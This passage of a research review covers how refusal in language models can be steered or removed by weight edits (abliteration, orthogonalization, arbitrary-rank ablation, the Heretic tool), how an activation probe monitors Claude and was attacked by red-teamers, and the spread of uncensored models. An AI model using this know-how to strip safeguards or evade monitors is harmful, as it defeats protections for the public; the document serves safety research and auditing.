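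The preference-optimized Gemma was the most robust of the nine models, yet steering it away from refusal cut its over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in attack success and little change in its general knowledge. The reasoning-augmented Gemma was more robust than the supervised one, and steering toward refusal lowered its attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 8 points for the supervised model. Both results are the opposite of what would be expected if robustness made steering harder.

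Llama was difficult to steer in all three versions. At a steering strength of 10, its accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions fell from about 30% to 4% in the reasoning-augmented version and to zero in the other two. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. However, activations differ in size between models, so the same strength may disturb Llama much more than Gemma.

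Nguyen and colleagues got poor results from smaller edits in every model where they tried them. In the supervised Gemma, where many attention heads had similar effects, steering a single head achieved little, as the theory of redundant signals predicts. In the preference-optimized Gemma, it increased over-refusal. In the supervised Llama, it made the model repeat itself, even though one head had a dominant effect. Developers therefore can't always make a precise correction, even when the mechanism is concentrated.

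In this comparison, preference optimization used a different and smaller set of training data, which may account for some of its advantage. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked their models only with text, so a model that was robust in their tests might still stop refusing after abliteration. Running the same steering tests on the ablation-resistant models from Yu and colleagues and Abu Shairah and colleagues would show whether that kind of robustness reduces the developer's control.

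## What deployed models show about internal monitors and refusal removal

Anthropic already guards hosted models by reading their activations, and other people have published thousands of open-weight models with refusal removed. The two settings differ in who controls the running model. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that developers can withdraw a hosted model and see who is using it and for what, but can't do either with an open-weight model.

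### A probe that guards Claude

Anthropic protects some Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate language models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers take a lot of compute because a second model reads every conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave most of that work to a linear probe, which reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

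The probe scores every token, so it can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. That makes training harder, because each example has one label for the whole conversation. Two conversations may open with the same innocent chemistry before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be half suspicious of that opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t a share of the training loss equal to

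exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

where z is the averaged score. If three positions in a harmful conversation score −3, −3 and 3, the last gets 99.5% of the weight, so the probe pays almost nothing for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting makes a single confident false alarm costly.

They trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had sought help with such weapons. With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a very small external classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

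The probe also made different mistakes from the external classifiers. Its scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's therefore stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers. A plausible reason for the difference is that external classifiers process the text separately, while the probe reads the guarded model's internal representation of it.

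This monitor reads all the model's layers, and it got worse as the researchers gave it fewer, so it doesn't depend on a narrow bottleneck. It also detects harmful content, which models represent separately from refusal. A developer can therefore monitor a model well even if no single direction controls the behaviour.

The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The table compares this version with three earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

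| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one when needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
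| Probe first, larger classifier when needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

With the probe, the system used about one-eighth as much compute as the two-stage design without it, and about one-fortieth as much as the single classifier. On the 7,000 test exchanges, a similar combination outperformed the Haiku classifier with one-hundredth of the compute needed to run that classifier on every exchange.

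The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the new system were just as vulnerable as the two-stage design, testers would have found at most one serious vulnerability about half the time. The two designs also guarded different Claude models.

Attackers can target the monitors themselves, and expert testers outside the main programme found broadly effective jailbreaks for the two-stage design. But a Claude user has to defeat the probe with text, while someone who has downloaded Llama can directly disable the refusal neuron that acts as its detector.

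### Monitoring larger models

Each new model needs a new probe because its activations are arranged differently. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, October 2026) measured how a probe's accuracy depends on model size and the number of labelled examples. Wu and Wei used 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained each probe on 32 to one million examples.

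The six tasks included spotting false statements, harmful requests, and harmful requests hidden inside jailbreaks. Each example was paired with a nearly identical one that had the opposite label, such as a request about printing banknotes and one about printing stage money. This pairing kept the probes from succeeding by recognizing a topic.

Wu and Wei define probe error as 1 minus the score on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With a million examples, the error fell steadily as models grew:

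E(N) = A / N^α

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. For false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. The error fell by about 14% with each doubling of size, from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. In the other four families, it fell by between 7% and 24% with each doubling.

With fewer examples, the error lies between this floor and chance. For D examples, it is approximately

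E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B was 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives an error of 0.32 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.18 for one with 72 billion. Larger models therefore need fewer labels as well as allowing better probes. When Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

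The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the formulas don't predict how well a probe will detect new kinds of attack. The formulas also cover only reading a model's internal state, not steering it. Evidence on whether steering works better or worse in larger models is mixed, so a larger model may be easier to monitor without being easier to steer.

All 20 were base models, which developers had not yet trained to refuse. This supports the earlier evidence that refusal training links refusal to signals already present in the model.

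### Uploads and sales of edited models

WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Heretic is an automated tool for removing refusal.

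These figures measure how many models are available, not how many people use them or for what. Uploaders choose their own tags, an "uncensored" model may come from fine-tuning, and several uploads may be versions of one model. Some edits also have nothing to do with dangerous requests. For example, Multiverse Computing (2026) offers versions of two Chinese models that it edited to answer politically sensitive questions.

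Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself show such a purpose. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found other models with similar descriptions still on the site in November.

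Tests of edited models are better evidence of what those models could do. Young tested eight abliterated models from Hugging Face, which refused 6.4% of harmful prompts on average. Four of them refused less than Young's own best edits of the same models, and their average scores on ability tests stayed within one percentage point of the originals' scores. When Young's larger edited models didn't refuse, a classifier judged 75.1% of their answers to be harmful.

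Stokel-Walker also describes tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, an edited version complied with every harmful request. Together these results suggest that an edited GLM-5.3 could help an attacker, though they don't show that anyone has used it in an attack.

In September 2026 the company Abliteration began selling access to an edited GLM-5.3. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company removed refusal by orthogonalization, the same kind of weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described. Customers can use the model through a web browser or connect their own software to it, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company argues that defenders of computer systems need to reproduce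 what attackers do.

Customers don't need the skill to edit GLM-5.3 or the hardware to run it. But the seller hosts the model, so it has the same control over its customers as any other host has. The seller told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

### Whether newer models are harder to edit

The developer of Heretic reports that removing a refusal direction works well on older models but often fails on the latest ones. If this is a general trend, model developers may have made refusal less concentrated, intentionally or not. Young tested this claim by comparing five newer models with their predecessors.

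Young used three methods that remove refusal directions, and added the J-space method for the smallest pair. The remaining method, arbitrary-rank ablation, searches for a change to each weight matrix it edits, rather than choosing a direction. The search looks for changes that make outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless prompts, while keeping outputs on harmless prompts as they were. These changes can span 50 dimensions per matrix, compared with one to six for the direction-based edits.

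Young tried 100 settings for each method. He kept the one that left the fewest refusals on a set of development prompts while barely changing the probabilities of the first word in answers to harmless prompts. WildGuard then classified the answers to the 972 test prompts. The table shows how many percentage points more often the newer model refused than the older one.

| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After arbitrary-rank ablation |
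|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal didn't become harder in every case, and random variation in the search could explain many of the differences. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random seed, remaining refusal typically changed by 9.4 points and once by 25.2. The 14.2-point increase in the last column disappeared. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits stands out clearly from this noise.

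The OLMo pair is also the best candidate for a change in how concentrated refusal is. The two original models refused about equally often. After one of the direction-based methods was applied, the older model still refused 3.6% of prompts and the newer one 65.0%. After arbitrary-rank ablation, they refused 13.3% and 10.8%. If refusal had spread over more directions, one would expect a narrow edit to fail where a broad one succeeds. Labunets produced a similar effect in a small OLMo 2 model by varying how refusals begin. But Young didn't measure how many directions either model uses, so later layers may instead be rebuilding the signal.

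Some models' design could also accidentally protect them from refusal removal. The OLMo and Gemma models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 1)/√2 and an edited layer produces (1, −1), which has no component along that direction. If rescaling then doubles the first number, the output becomes (2, −1), which restores a component of about 0.7 along the refusal direction.

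Young corrected one direction-based method for this rescaling. The correction lowered remaining refusal by 7.5 points in the newer OLMo model and by 3.1 in the older one, so the rescaling explains little of the gap between them. In Gemma 4, the correction lowered refusal by 19.9 points, but the model lost 21.4 points on ability tests.

Results on Gemma 4 show that a single test can mislead. Ablating the difference of averages did not reduce refusals, which went from 89.3% of prompts before the edit to 90.1% after it, but arbitrary-rank ablation cut them to 0.6%. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused slightly more often on average than its predecessor. The increase came from 200 requests for malicious code, on which its refusal rate was 49.3 points higher, while its rate on the other 772 prompts was 6.8 points lower.

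In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused far more often than the older one before any edit, but after the edits the two refused about equally often. The newer model's developer had added refusals without making them harder to remove.

Young recommends that anyone auditing a model use both kinds of edit, repeat each search, and draw prompts from several sources. Computing time is not a major obstacle, since a search on one of the larger models typically took 18 minutes on a single processor with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with arbitrary-rank ablation.

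### Size, training and the spread of refusal

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, found no tendency for refusal to be harder to remove from larger models, even though these might have more room to spread it out. They tested 24 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion parameters. Editing 30% of the layers reduced refusals by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. The reduction was zero in Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) and 22.8 points in Kimi K2 (a trillion).

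Hadetskyi and colleagues consider safety training and model design better predictors of how much refusal falls than model size. Refusal typically fell by about 30 points in models trained with direct preference optimization and by 5–8 points in models trained with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. But all the GRPO models came from the Qwen3 family, so the effect of the training method can't be separated from the effects of the developer's other choices. Results also differ by more than 37 points between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which were both trained with GRPO.

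A model that resists one edit may still be changed by another. Mistral Small barely changed under this edit, but one of Young's methods cut refusals in a slightly later version from 73.6% to 4.0%. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusal from the models that resisted theirs.

Their choice of prompts may have contributed to that resistance. The three researchers work for a security company, Cracken AI, and wanted a model that would help with authorized hacking but still refuse other harmful requests, so they computed the directions from harmful and harmless prompts that were all about cybersecurity. Matching topics had failed in Petrov's small model, but it worked in many of these 24 models.

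In Kimi K2, the edit cut refusals of harmful cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7%. The model still refused between 44% and 100% of requests on five other subjects, although those figures seem to rest on only 16 prompts each. The edit was less selective on prompts from public test sets, where refusals fell from 88% to 51% for cybercrime and from 98% to 74% for misinformation. The edited model also complied less as requests grew less similar to those used to compute the directions.

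A single switch for all harmful requests wouldn't allow even this partial separation. However precise the edit is, to the security company it is useful steering, while to the original developer it removes a safeguard.

In nine of the models, Hadetskyi and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which layers to edit. Spacing the edits evenly worked at least as well as editing the layers with the strongest refusal signal, and in some models it reduced refusal by about 70 points more. Refusal in those models therefore depends on many layers. But the edit removed only one direction from each layer, so a behaviour can be spread across layers and still be concentrated within each one. Anyone with the weights can edit many layers almost as easily as a few.

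*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, a December 2025 study also by Young, gives indirect evidence about how concentrated refusal is. Young used Heretic to edit eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which then refused between 2 and 54 of every 100 harmful prompts. If refusal is concentrated and separate from other behaviour, an edit should remove it without changing answers to harmless prompts. If refusal is entangled with other abilities, the edit should remove less of it and change those answers more. The models that kept more refusals did tend to change more on harmless prompts (correlation 0.87).

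That correlation depends heavily on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM 2 12B, and falls to about 0.31 without them. Zephyr 7B, the model with only two refusals left, may have had few to begin with, because its makers hadn't trained it specifically for safety.

The damage also depended on the tool. Yi-1.5-9B lost 18.8 points on school mathematics when Young edited it with Heretic, but gained 1.5 points with another tool. A drop in math scores therefore doesn't prove that refusal and mathematics rely on the same internal mechanisms.

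Both this study and the one by Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusals by keywords. In a check of 900 answers from edited models, keyword matching classed 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% that way. The results differed mainly because many answers included a warning and then helped anyway. Some of the apparent resistance in these comparisons may just be leftover disclaimers.

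The OLMo pair would be a good test of whether concentration makes released models easier both to steer and to hijack, because its training data are public and the two original models refuse about equally often. If the newer model uses more refusal directions, researchers could check whether its developer also finds that model harder to correct.
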